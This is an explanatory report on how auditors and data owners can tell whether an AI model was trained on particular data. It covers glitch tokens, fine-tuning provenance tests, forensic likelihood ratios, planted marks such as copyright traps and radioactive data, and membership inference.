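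Tokens that hardly ever appeared in a model's training data are called "glitch tokens" because they can make the model behave strangely. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents methods for finding them and attributes them to tokenizers being created separately from model training. An auditor with access to the weights can look for tokens whose embeddings show little sign of training. Each one could be evidence of text that was in the tokenizer's data but not the model's.

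Many unused tokens are empty entries that the developers reserved. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) finds that a Qwen model effectively doesn't use about 6,000 tokens, or 3.87% of its vocabulary. Some are fragments of program code, which may well come from the tokenizer's training text, but others are reserved entries. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* reports about 936 tokens with unusually small embeddings in a gpt-oss model, and these also include reserved entries. An auditor should remove reserved entries before counting anything as evidence.

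Code models may have the most specific odd tokens. *From Where Words Come* (2026) reports that 44% of the under-trained tokens in the code model StarCoder2 are variable names or parts of them, and attributes this to tokenizers that fit too closely to a few large code repositories. A long, unusual variable name could lead an auditor to the project that uses it, which a gambling phrase can't do. But programmers copy code freely, so the auditor would still have to check where else the name occurs.

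### Two tests for fine-tuning data

Companies often fine-tune an existing model on a smaller, specialized dataset, such as medical conversations. A dataset owner who suspects that a model was trained on their data can compare the two, whereas most auditors don't have the data. Two methods from 2026 use the owner's data in this way but need very different access.

In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs only black-box access to the model and a sample of the owner's data. They first collect outputs with prompts that suggest no topic, such as a blank question or the word "however". They then make small random changes to the outputs' embeddings, turn the results back into text, and use that text as new prompts. This avoids prompting the model with the owner's texts, which could lead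 a model that wasn't trained on them to imitate them.

The method then scores how similar the outputs are to the owner's data in both meaning and word choice, on a scale from 0 to 1. It reports use of the data only if the score is above 0.5 by more than chance could explain. The researchers fine-tuned three models on medical and legal texts and compared the outputs with the training sources and with unrelated datasets from the same fields. On average, the test detected 95.62% of real uses, with a false positive rate of 4.38%. It also worked on a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 nano, a commercial OpenAI model, scoring above 0.76 for the right source and about 0.42 for the wrong one.

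These results are promising, but the error rates may not hold for other data. They are averages over a range of settings in which the test was stable, and the unrelated material came from only three datasets. The margin was also narrow: the lowest score for a real use was 0.525, and the highest for an unrelated dataset was about 0.48. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is weaker when two datasets are very similar or when the owner's data is a small part of a large mixture.

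One of the most distinctive words in a set of medical conversations from HealthCareMagic, an online clinic, is "ChatDoctor", the name of the research project that published them. Patients and doctors at the clinic would have had no reason to write it, so the project presumably added it while preparing the data. The word was also distinctive in the fine-tuned models' outputs. It would point to the published dataset, whereas the medical vocabulary around it could have come from the clinic's own records or from another clinic.

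The second method, from *idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026), needs the model's weights. It applies to classifiers, such as a model that labels texts by emotion. If the word "rain" happens to appear mostly in sad texts in a dataset, a classifier trained on that dataset will tend to associate "rain" with sadness. The method measures how strongly the classifier associates thousands of words with each label. The auditor then trains a second classifier on the suspected dataset alone, starting from the same pretrained model, and checks how closely the two sets of associations match.

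The researchers tested this on small classifiers with 14 million parameters. They measured the chance that a model trained on the dataset would score higher than one trained without it; guessing would give 50%. The method reached 98.0% on emotion datasets, about 8% better than the best competing method. On medical texts, it beat every competing method by more than 60%, but this test favored it because the researchers had made the datasets by splitting one corpus by topic. It did about 3% worse than the best alternative at recognizing datasets used to identify a writer's native language, which had fewer words in common.

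An auditor will rarely both have a commercial model's weights and know which pretrained model it started from. Gobeajă and colleagues warn that even when the auditor has both, a closely related dataset could produce an equally high score. A match is therefore good evidence that the developer used the tested dataset or one much like it, but the auditor needs comparisons with similar datasets to tell which.

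## How strongly does a trace point to one source?

An auditor who finds an agency's logo in a generated video has to consider how likely the logo would be to appear if the developer had taken nothing from the agency. Forensic examiners do the same when they find glass on a suspect's jacket and consider how likely it would be to match the broken window if it came from somewhere else.

### The likelihood ratio

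Forensic scientists express the strength of such evidence as a *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if A is true) / P(evidence if B is true).

A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help decide between A and B. According to *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence*, the great majority of experts in forensic statistics support using such ratios. The international standard for interpretation, ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), also covers them. In its current guidance for England and Wales, *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator prefers a calculated ratio wherever there are enough data.

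The probability that A is true depends on both the ratio and the odds of A before the trace was found. Suppose using an agency's clips would make a logo 80 times as likely to appear. If the auditor had put the odds that the developer used them at 1 to 100 beforehand, the logo raises those odds to 80 to 100, a probability of about 44%. Lawyers call confusing the ratio with this probability the prosecutor's fallacy.

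The choice of B matters just as much. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) compares the named source with one picked at random from a population of alternatives. For a JPEG grid, that population is every website that compresses pictures in the same way, so the ratio is close to 1. For a legible Shutterstock logo, the ratio is very large because other agencies don't put Shutterstock's name on their clips. However, the dispute is about how the logo got into the model, not whose it is.

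The Forensic Science Regulator tells experts to separate "source level" questions, such as whether a fiber came from a certain coat, from "activity level" questions, such as what the wearer did. The court decides whether it was a crime. A logo is usually enough to identify whose mark it is, but it is much weaker evidence of what the developer did.

### Rival explanations

A source's mark can reach a model's output in at least six ways.

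| Explanation | How the mark gets there | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct collection | The developer downloads marked files from the source's site | Traces of items that no other site carries |
| Copies on other sites | The developer downloads reposts | Mostly popular items, sometimes with the other site's mark |
| A shared corpus | The developer uses a collection that somebody else assembled | The same odd items in other models trained on that corpus |
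| Another model's outputs | The developer trains on material in which another model drew the mark | The other model's habits in the same outputs |
| The prompt | The user's text or image contains the mark | The mark disappears with neutral prompts |
| Generic imitation | The model has learned that such pictures carry lettering, and improvises some | Garbled or invented names |

Copies are often the hardest alternative sources to rule out. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp found that nearly 155 million pictures in LAION-5B, about one in every forty, came from Pinterest. Pinterest's users mostly save pictures from elsewhere, so a photographer's work could enter the corpus even if nobody collected it from the photographer's own site.

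A work can also influence a model that never trained on a copy of it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and that a developer removed every passage of her books from a model's training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", an equally common name, because it would have trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about the books.

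A shared corpus can give several developers' models the same mark. Buschek and Thorp say Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were both trained partly on LAION-5B. A developer who follows the links in LAION or WebVid may also download files directly from the agency's own servers, even though someone else chose the files.

Some speech models may well have been trained on Whisper's transcripts. DeepSeek-V3 might also have been trained on GPT-4o's outputs, since some of its answers closely resemble GPT-4o's.

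Two of these explanations came up when the New York Times sued OpenAI over articles that ChatGPT had reproduced almost word for word. OpenAI (2024) replied that the articles were years old and had spread to several other websites, and that the newspaper had often put long excerpts into its prompts. Fortune (2024) reported that the newspaper's lawyer, Ian Crosby, answered that OpenAI had conceded using the Times's work. Crosby could be right even if the model learned the articles from other websites, since the copies are still the Times's work.

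### A worked example

Suppose an auditor generates a fixed number of videos with neutral prompts and sees an agency's logo. The numbers below are invented. The prior is the probability the auditor assigned to each explanation before the test. The next column is the probability of seeing the logo in the test if that explanation were true.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of seeing the mark | Prior × chance | Posterior |
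|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked files from the agency's own site | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.160 | 34% |
| Marked copies from elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.300 | 64% |
| Another model's outputs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 2% |
| No marked material | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.4% |

The products add up to 0.472, and dividing each product by this total gives the posterior, the probability after seeing the logo. The table has no row for a shared corpus, because its files belong in the first or second row depending on where they came from. It also has no row for the prompt, because the auditor wrote the prompts. The last row covers both generic imitation and developers who used only clean files.

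The first two rows together make up 0.460 of the 0.472, so the auditor can now be 97% sure that the developer trained on marked material. But the probability that the files came from the agency's own site is only about one in three. The logo hardly helps the auditor distinguish direct collection from copies, because it is almost as likely with copies as with direct collection.

An expert could quote very different ratios from this table, and all of them would be correct:

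- Direct collection against no marked material: 0.8 / 0.01 = 80.
- Direct collection against another model's outputs: 0.8 / 0.1 = 8.
- Direct collection against copies: 0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.3.

On the Forensic Science Regulator's scale, a ratio of 80 means the evidence is "more probable" under the first explanation, 8 means "slightly more probable", and 1.3 means the evidence doesn't help decide between the explanations. An agency's lawyer would prefer a ratio of 80. The regulator wants experts to disclose when their alternative explanation is simply a denial of the accusation, since this tends to produce the highest ratio.

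Experts also tend to choose words that are too strong. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* reports that most examiners found "strong support" that one pair of face pictures showed the same person. The calculated likelihood ratio was about 27, but a European scale uses those words only for ratios of at least 10,000. Toback called a watermark that two chatbots shared "proof", with no calculated ratio to support the word.

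The conclusion about the agency's site depends heavily on the priors. Another auditor could reasonably start with 0.5 for direct collection and 0.2 for copies, which would raise the posterior for direct collection from 34% to 75%. The probability that the developer used marked material would barely change, from 97% to 98%.

Better evidence about the route would have to be something that copies would rarely produce. Suppose the model also completes, word for word, the agency's catalog descriptions of clips that a search finds on no other site. If the chance of this is 0.5 with direct collection and 0.05 with any other explanation, the posterior for direct collection rises from 34% to 84%.

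Seeing the logo ten times wouldn't have the same effect, because a model that has learned the logo will draw it repeatedly whichever site the clips came from. The regulator uses the term "double-counting" for treating ten logos as ten separate observations, each with the ratio of 1.3. An auditor who did this would arrive at 88% for direct collection without having learned anything new about the route.

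### Where the probabilities come from

Measuring the chance of a false alarm directly would require retraining the suspected model several times without the marked material and counting how often the mark still appeared. An outsider can't do this, because the data and methods are secret and the training is too expensive. Zhang and colleagues argue that membership inference therefore can't prove that a commercial model trained on somebody's data. The problem is less serious for a legible logo, which a model is unlikely to produce by chance, but the auditor still has to estimate the chance of a false alarm some other way.

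The auditor could run the same test on comparison models with known training data. If 8 out of 10 models trained on the agency's previews show the logo, the estimate for direct collection is 0.8, but with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The 0.01 in the last row is harder to support. As in the placeholder test, if none of 20 models trained without marked material showed the logo, the false positive rate could still be as high as 14%. The auditor would need about 300 such models to lower this limit to 1%.

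In the example, using 14% instead of 1% reduces the ratio from 80 to about 6. The probability that the developer used marked material falls only from 97% to 92%, so the main conclusion holds even with a very cautious estimate. The Forensic Science Regulator tells experts to give only the order of magnitude of the ratio when data are limited, and experts who rely on experience alone have to say so.

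A second control uses decoys, which are marks from sources the developer could not have used. An auditor might look for the logo of an agency that opened after the model's release. The release date is a safer cutoff than the developer's stated end date for its data, because Zhang and colleagues point out that stated dates can be inaccurate and that some developers admit to using later data. Whoever reads blurry lettering in the outputs shouldn't know which logos are decoys. If they find decoys about as often as the real logo, the sightings of the real logo are probably due to generic imitation or wishful reading.

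Good decoys closely resemble the real mark. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests that correctly flag a training item often also flag similar items the model never saw. Mansour and Heckel's classifier similarly confused C4 with other web pages. A test that rejects only very different decoys may therefore be detecting a type of mark, such as gray lettering across the middle of a picture, rather than one agency's logo.

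Decoys also can't replace comparison models. Zhang and colleagues imagine a model that, through the luck of training, has a 50% chance of behaving oddly on one text it never saw, but always behaves normally on other unseen texts. A test on the other texts would suggest a false positive rate of zero, when the true rate for that one text is 50%. The same could happen with a logo. Ranking the real mark among decoys gives a reliable error rate only if the owner chose the mark at random, which is possible with some planted marks.

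The auditor should also settle on the prompts before generating anything. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) offer a good model in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, which studies how image generators imitate faces and art styles. They used five prompts with 200 random starting points each, for 1,000 images per person or style. They also avoided prompts that matched training captions, to make copies of particular training images less likely. Only one of the five appeared in the 2.3 billion captions of LAION's English collection, where it occurred three times. Their prompts named the person or style, but prompts that test for a logo should mention neither the agency nor stock footage.

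### Choosing the most striking outputs

A tester who generates many outputs and publishes only the best one can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a model trained without marked material draws something resembling the agency's logo in 1 in 1,000 outputs, and a model trained on a lot of marked material does so in 20 in 1,000. If the tester generates a single output and it contains such a logo, the likelihood ratio is 20.

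Now suppose the tester generates 2,000 outputs and shows a judge one with the logo. The marked model would almost certainly produce at least one such picture, but the unmarked model would also do so 86% of the time. The ratio is now only about 1.2, even though the judge sees the same picture.

Counting the outputs that contain the logo helps distinguish the two models, even though a single such picture from either might look damning. Out of 2,000 outputs, the unmarked model should produce about 2 with the logo and the marked model about 40. A count of 40 would be excellent evidence that the model had learned the logo, while a count of 2 would be evidence against heavy use of marked material.

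Looking for many marks at once has a similar effect. If each of 50 logos has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. An auditor can still explore freely, since that is how people first notice traces, but should then test the suspected mark on new outputs with fixed prompts. The Forensic Science Regulator makes a similar distinction between "investigative" opinions, which suggest explanations but don't indicate the strength of the evidence, and "evaluative" ones, which weigh the findings under two competing accounts.

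OpenAI suggested that the New York Times had either told the model to reproduce the articles or "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts". Picking examples from many attempts weakens the evidence much less for a long passage than for a logo, because a model that had never seen the passage would hardly ever write it word for word, even over many attempts. The objection therefore bears more on how often ordinary users would see such copies than on whether OpenAI used the articles. The same reasoning applies to long, specific credits in Whisper's transcripts.

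### When no mark appears

If an auditor sees no mark in *n* independent outputs, the mark's true rate could still be above zero. For a rate *r*, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1,000 clean outputs, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. This holds only for the prompts tested, and only if the outputs are independent. A thousand clean frames from ten videos count as ten observations, so the 95% upper bound rises to about 26%.

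A low rate is not strong evidence that the developer avoided the material. In the worked example, the chance of not seeing the logo is 0.2 with direct collection, 0.4 with copies, 0.9 with another model's outputs and 0.99 with no marked material. Not seeing the logo would have lowered the probability that the developer used marked files from 70% to 45%, and seeing it would have raised that probability to 97%. A positive result is therefore much more informative than a negative one in this test.

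A more sensitive test would make the logo's absence more informative. If the test showed the logo for 99% of models trained on marked files, a negative result would reduce the probability that a model was trained on such files to about 2%. But an auditor can rarely justify such a high figure for a commercial model, because the developer may have cropped out the logo before training or may block outputs that contain it. Some traces are also too faint for a model to learn, as the JPEG grid in ImageNet was for the models Corvi and colleagues tested.

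Even if the auditor could show that no marked files were in the training data, the developer might have trained on clips it licensed from the agency without the logo. In its reply to the Times, OpenAI lists training on material that isn't publicly available among the aims of its partnerships with news organizations, and such material need not carry a public website's mark. The auditor can word the finding carefully by following the Forensic Science Regulator's recommendation for laboratory reports, under which an examiner can state as a fact that a test found none of a material, but not that none was present.

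### How much material a trace implies

A model can learn a recognizable feature from very few examples. Verma and colleagues estimated how many training images three Stable Diffusion models need before they begin to imitate a person or an art style. For each of several hundred people and styles, they counted the training images that showed it and measured how closely the generated pictures resembled the real ones. The resemblance jumped at between 200 and 600 images, or one in every 4 to 12 million in a collection of 2.3 billion.

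These figures are estimates, because the researchers compared different people and styles within existing models and assumed that all were about equally easy to learn. Measuring the threshold directly would require training new models on different numbers of images of the same person or style. They estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a single person or style with 100,000 images. The threshold for a logo may also be different. A logo is easier to learn than a face because it looks nearly the same every time, but a model probably needs more examples before it draws one without being asked.

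An auditor who sees a recognizable mark can't tell from that alone whether the developer used a few hundred marked files or millions. How often the mark appears in neutral outputs is more helpful, since that rate roughly follows the mark's share of the training data. But to convert the share into a number of files, the auditor needs to know the size of the whole collection, which developers often keep secret.

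The number of files can also differ from the number of works. One popular clip reposted a thousand times adds a thousand logos to the training data, and licensed clips without logos add none. To find out how much of its archive a developer had used, an agency would need to see the training data or the developer's records.

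## What changes when the data owner plants the mark?

An auditor who finds a logo or a placeholder has to estimate how often it would turn up in a model that never trained on the source's material, usually with few comparison models. A data owner can avoid this problem with a *planted mark*, a change made to the data before release in order to test later whether a model trained on it. If the owner picks the mark at random from many equally suitable ones and keeps the others secret, a model that never saw the data can favor the chosen mark only by chance, and the owner can calculate the probability of that happening.

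### The rank test

Zhang and colleagues reject membership inference as proof except when the data carries a randomly chosen mark. In their example, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article. To test a model, the publisher compares how well it predicts the published number with how well it predicts other numbers the publisher could have drawn.

Suppose an owner draws one of 1,000 marks at random and publishes the data with it, and the model predicts that mark best. If the model never trained on the data, the draw didn't affect which mark it predicts best, so the owner had a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing that mark. This is the *p-value*, the chance of a result at least this strong if the developer didn't use the data. More generally, if the developer didn't use the data, the published mark has a chance of at most *k*/*K* of ranking among the top *k* of *K* marks. An owner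 who accepts any rank in the top 10 out of 1,000 as evidence of training therefore has a false positive rate of at most 1%.

The calculation works because the owner draws the string at random. Even if a model happens to assign an unusually high probability to one string it was not trained on, this misleads the test only if the owner draws that string.

To convert a p-value into a likelihood ratio, an owner also needs to estimate how often the published mark would come first in a model that had trained on it. If that is 80% of the time and the p-value is 0.001, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.001 = 800. An auditor who had put the odds of use at 1 to 100 would then raise them to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

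The model must also have no other way to learn which mark the owner drew. Harry Potter's name would fail this condition. Zhang and colleagues suggest putting a meaningless string in the hidden code of a web page, which hardly anyone but a crawler would read. The owner must record the choice in advance, because claiming the winning mark after seeing the scores always gives a perfect result. Testing many models weakens the evidence, just as looking for many logos does.

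A successful test shows that the marked version of the data influenced the model, but not how that version reached the model, because reposts carry the mark too. An owner could partly solve this by planting different marks in different releases. A stock agency, for example, could put one hidden mark in its free previews and another in the files it licenses.

### Radioactive data

In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) planted marks in photographs used to train image classifiers. They argue that an ordinary hidden watermark would leave "no exploitable trace", because a classifier ignores whatever doesn't help it tell the classes apart. This argument applies only to classifiers, since a generator learns to reproduce the whole picture, including any logos.

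The researchers solved this by making the mark useful to the classifier. A classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features. For each class, it has a direction in the space of features, and it assigns a picture to the class whose direction best fits the picture's features. The owner picks a random direction for each class and changes the pixels of that class's pictures very slightly, so that their features move in that direction. A classifier trained on these pictures should tilt its own direction for the class toward the one the owner picked.

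The main test requires the weights and measures the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For unrelated directions in a space of *d* dimensions, the similarity averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. With 512 features the standard deviation is about 0.044, so a similarity of 0.2 would be very unlikely by chance. The owner then combines the results for all the classes. If the suspected classifier learned its features from scratch, the owner must first translate those features into the ones used by the network that made the marks.

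The researchers tested this on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures. When they marked 1% of the pictures and trained a classifier from scratch, the p-value was about 1 in 10,000. Random cropping during training made the marks easier to detect. Without it, the p-value at 1% was about 0.2, which is very weak evidence.

Without access to the model's weights, an owner can compare the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the right answer, on marked and unmarked pictures. This worked only when at least 20% of the training pictures had marks. The researchers also trained a second network to imitate the first one's outputs and examined the second network's weights. This worked when as few as 2% of the first network's training pictures had marks. So a network trained on another network's answers can acquire the mark without training on any marked pictures.

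The tool in *Anonymity Unveiled* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2025) needs far fewer marked pictures. It makes a user's pictures unusual enough for a classifier to memorize them. With marks on 0.005% to 0.1% of the training data, it detected 100% of real uses on average, with no false positives, using only the classifier's outputs. But this measured false positive rate is not guaranteed, because Chen and Pattabiraman set the threshold with pictures the model had not trained on, instead of ranking a randomly drawn mark against its alternatives.

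They also describe a design by other researchers that does use a random draw. The owner makes two slightly different copies of each item and publishes one at random. A model trained on neither copy should prefer the published one about half the time. If a model prefers the published copy for 65 of 100 items, the p-value is about 0.002. The owner has to mark 1% to 10% of the dataset for this design to work.

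### Random strings and copyright traps

The simplest mark for text is a string of random characters. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) adds the same string to the end of every document in a collection, then compares a model's loss on that string with its loss on other random strings. This comparison requires access to the model's probabilities.

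In small models trained from scratch, marking more documents helped up to about 200, and longer strings gave clearer results. As more unmarked text was added to a fixed set of 256 marked documents, the mark faded in a model with 70 million parameters but hardly at all in one with 410 million.

Both models are tiny by current standards, so Wei and colleagues also tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters whose training data is mostly public. They checked whether it had learned hashes that programmers had posted on a question-and-answer site. A hash is a long, random-looking code that a program computes from a file. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred about 90 times or more, and some of the longest after only 12 occurrences. Nobody planted these hashes, but the result suggests that a large model can learn a planted string without thousands of repetitions.

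Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, had much less success with a smaller model, CroissantLLM, which has 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 3 trillion tokens. They generated passages with a language model, inserted each one repeatedly into a different public-domain book, and added the books to CroissantLLM's training data. They named these passages traps after the fictitious streets that mapmakers add to catch copyists.

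The table shows how often a trap from the training data scored as more familiar than a similar trap the researchers left out. Guessing would give 50%.

| Length of trap | 100 copies in the book | 1,000 copies in the book |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 52.4% | 55.7% |
| 50 tokens | 52.1% | 62.7% |
| 100 tokens | 63.9% | 74.8% |

The best result required a thousand copies of a 100-token trap, which would roughly double the length of the average book, from 98,000 tokens to 198,000. Meeus and colleagues suggest that online publishers could hide traps in a page's code, where readers wouldn't see them.

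The 74.8% is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the scores of used and unused traps follow bell curves of the same width, a used trap would rank in the top 1% of its alternatives only about 8% of the time. An owner with many marked books could get much stronger evidence by combining their results, if the developer had used all of them.

BLOOM probably did better because of its size. It has about 135 times as many parameters as CroissantLLM and trained on about a ninth as much text. Hashes are also harder to predict than generated passages. Meeus and colleagues found that, for the longest and most repeated traps, the score rose from about 65% for predictable traps to about 80% for unpredictable ones.

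A developer can also easily delete exact copies as duplicates, so *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) considers traps whose copies differ slightly from one another.

### Cue and reply

Many chat services don't return probabilities, so a data owner may have to rely on the text of the model's answers. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) presents a mark designed for this situation. It consists of invisible Unicode characters, so readers see exactly the text the author wrote.

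The method has five steps:

1. The owner draws a set of marks, such as 100, and picks one of them at random to publish. Each mark has a *cue* of 20 invisible characters and a *reply* of 12.
2. The owner divides each document into alternating parts. One part contains most of the cue, repeated between the words. The next contains the end of the cue followed by the reply, also repeated.
3. A model fine-tuned on the documents may learn that the reply follows the cue.
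4. The owner prompts the suspected model with text that contains the whole cue and checks whether its answer contains the reply.
5. The owner does the same with the unused marks, and claims that the developer used the documents only if the published mark ranks first and has produced at least one reply.

The fifth step also deals with the problem of prompts that contain the mark. If a model tended to answer invisible characters with more invisible characters, the unused marks should produce their replies about as often as the published mark produces its own.

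The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on blog posts, poems and news articles, usually with marks on 40 of 1,000 documents. They detected 29 of 30 marks. No unused mark drew its reply in more than 100,000 prompts, so the observed false positive rate was zero. However, ranking first among 100 marks guarantees only that the rate is at most 1%. To guarantee a rate of at most 1 in 1,000, an owner would have to test 999 unused marks.

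The number of marked documents seemed to matter more than their share of the data. After the researchers fine-tuned Mistral, one of the two models, on blog posts, it gave the reply to 6% of prompts when 30 documents were marked and 43% when 50 were. Adding unmarked documents didn't consistently weaken the effect, even when the marked ones made up only 0.25% of the total. A blogger would probably find nothing with ten posts but have a good chance of detecting the mark with a hundred.

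All of these tests used adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged. In slides from June 2026, Li and colleagues still describe the method as designed for supervised fine-tuning. *SLIM* (2026) is also meant for owners of only a small part of a corpus. Its marks pair similar openings with very different continuations, which could be a problem for an owner who wants to preserve the text's meaning.

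### Word pairs and watermarks that carry over

An owner can also hide a mark in ordinary words. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, randomly selected 250 pairs of common words and had GPT-5 edit a dataset so that the words in each pair appeared together more often. They collected 20,000 texts from each suspected model and checked whether the selected pairs were more strongly linked in those texts than other pairs.

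Suppose 2% of all possible pairs are unusually strongly linked in a model's output. If the model never saw the dataset, about 5 of the 250 drawn pairs should be among them. If 15 are, the p-value is about 1 in 5,000. As in the rank test, this calculation needs no assumptions about how the developer trained the model.

The researchers fine-tuned four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 marked test questions. With a false positive rate of 5%, they detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs. They also mixed one of the datasets with unmarked text. When marked text made up 3.3% of the tokens, the typical result was still significant for all four models, but at 0.7% it was significant only for the two largest.

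Huang and colleagues compared their method with a watermark that AI companies can add to their models' output. For each new token, a secret key sorts the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the model slightly favors green tokens. A model trained on this text can pick up a faint preference for the same tokens. Researchers call such watermarks "radioactive", the same term they use for the marked photographs. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that a test can detect the preference with high confidence when only 5% of the training text has the watermark.

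Detection depended heavily on the type of access. With access to the model's probabilities, Huang and colleagues got typical p-values below 1 in 10 million for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the same test often failed on a 3-billion-parameter one. With generated text alone, they detected the carried-over watermark in 10 of 60 runs. A different text watermark, designed for detection from generated text, was detected in 36 of 60.

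This kind of mark could help determine whether DeepSeek trained its model on GPT-4o's answers. If OpenAI had watermarked those answers, a clear preference for the watermark's green tokens in the output of DeepSeek's model would show that the model had learned from the answers, though perhaps through a public dataset.

### Marks in image generators

Image generators can pass a hidden mark from their training pictures to their output. Research on *artificial fingerprints* showed this with GANs by hiding a string of bits in the training pictures and using a decoder to read the same string from generated ones. If the owner draws 30 bits at random, a model that wasn't trained on the marked pictures has about a one in a billion chance of matching all of them.

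In *ProMark*, Asnani, Collomosse and colleagues gave each concept in the training data, such as an artist or a stock template, its own string. The decoder identified the right concept 100% of the time with 10 concepts and 82% of the time with 65,536, even though the larger test had only 24 pictures per concept. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the test pictures already had the mark before the model added noise to them and restored them. Accuracy was 87% on entirely new pictures from a model with 1,000 concepts, at the mark strength the researchers recommend.

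ProMark also needs the developer's help. Asnani and colleagues marked all the training pictures and added a training penalty for losing the marks. Without the penalty, accuracy fell from 100% to 2%. The method would suit a developer who wants to credit or pay contributors, but it is no use to an artist who suspects a developer of using pictures without permission.

In *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared four marks that don't require the developer's help. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 in several ways on portraits, Pokémon pictures and paintings. DiffusionShield had a detection accuracy close to 100% throughout, while SIREN stayed between 52% and 58%, about the same as guessing. The other two varied widely. DIAGNOSIS, for example, ranged from 18% to 98% depending on the pictures and the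 type of fine-tuning.

When only 20% to 80% of the pictures had marks, DiffusionShield still worked well, but DIAGNOSIS became much less accurate and the other two failed. The comparison includes no false positive rates for models fine-tuned on clean pictures, so even an accuracy near 100% doesn't show how often a detector would flag an innocent developer's model.

These tests were also very small, with 10 pictures per fine-tuning run, according to the benchmark's supplement. That is realistic for someone imitating one artist with a public model, but it provides little evidence about ten pictures among the billions that a developer might use to train a new one. The supplement also reports accuracies of 70% to 98% on the larger SDXL.

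### Limits of planted marks

The table shows the conditions under which researchers tested the main methods.

| Mark | Access needed | Amount marked | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive data | Weights, or the model's loss if 20% is marked | 1% of pictures or more | Image classifiers, trained from scratch |
| Random strings | Probabilities | 256 documents with one string each | Up to 410 million parameters, trained from scratch |
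| Copyright traps | Probabilities | Up to 1,000 copies in one book | 1.3 billion parameters, trained from scratch |
| Cue and reply | Text only | Usually 40 documents, at least 0.25% of the total | 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned |
| Word pairs | Text only | 1,000 questions, 0.7% of tokens or more | 2 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned |
| Carried-over watermark | Probabilities for good results | The same 1,000 questions | The same models, fine-tuned |
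| ProMark | Pictures, and control of the training | All pictures | Diffusion models, from scratch and fine-tuned |
| DiffusionShield | Pictures only | At least 20% of the pictures | Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuned |

For language models, the methods that need only text have worked only on fine-tuned models, where a few dozen documents can be a noticeable part of the data. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, uses far more text, and Huang and colleagues call detection at that scale an open problem. The copyright traps went through a realistic pretraining run, but they were hard to detect even with access to the model's probabilities. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a mark learned in pretraining survives the later fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot.

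The owner also has to plant the mark before a developer collects the data. A photographer whose pictures are already in LAION-5B can mark new work, or replace the old files on a website, but the unmarked copies will still circulate. If a developer trains on those copies, the test won't detect their use.

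## How do traces compare with membership inference and dataset inference?

An owner who didn't mark the data in time can still test whether a model predicts it suspiciously well. Membership inference does this for a single item and dataset inference for a whole collection. Both can work when the data carries no recognizable trace, but they depend on a comparison with data the model did not train on, and a difference in preprocessing between the two sets can ruin that comparison.

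### How membership inference scores an item

The simplest score is the model's loss on the item, since models usually predict items they trained on slightly better than others. But some items are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them. For example, any decent language model has a low loss on a page that counts from 1 to 1,000.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to correct for this. A tester can compare the model's loss with how far an ordinary compression program shrinks the text, or look only at the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability. A tester can also check whether the model predicts the original text better than a slightly altered copy, such as one with some words replaced by synonyms.

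A stronger correction uses *reference models*, which the tester trains for the purpose. Each one gets a random half of a large pool of items, so about half of the reference models train on any given item. The tester then checks which half the suspected model resembles:

score = P(this loss if the model trained on the item) / P(this loss if it did not).

Suppose the loss on an article averages 2.9 in the reference models that trained on it and 3.0 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the losses follow bell curves and the suspected model's loss is 2.85, the score is about 2.7, which is weak evidence of training. For an easier article, with averages of 2.5 and 2.6, the same loss of 2.85 gives a score of only 0.05.

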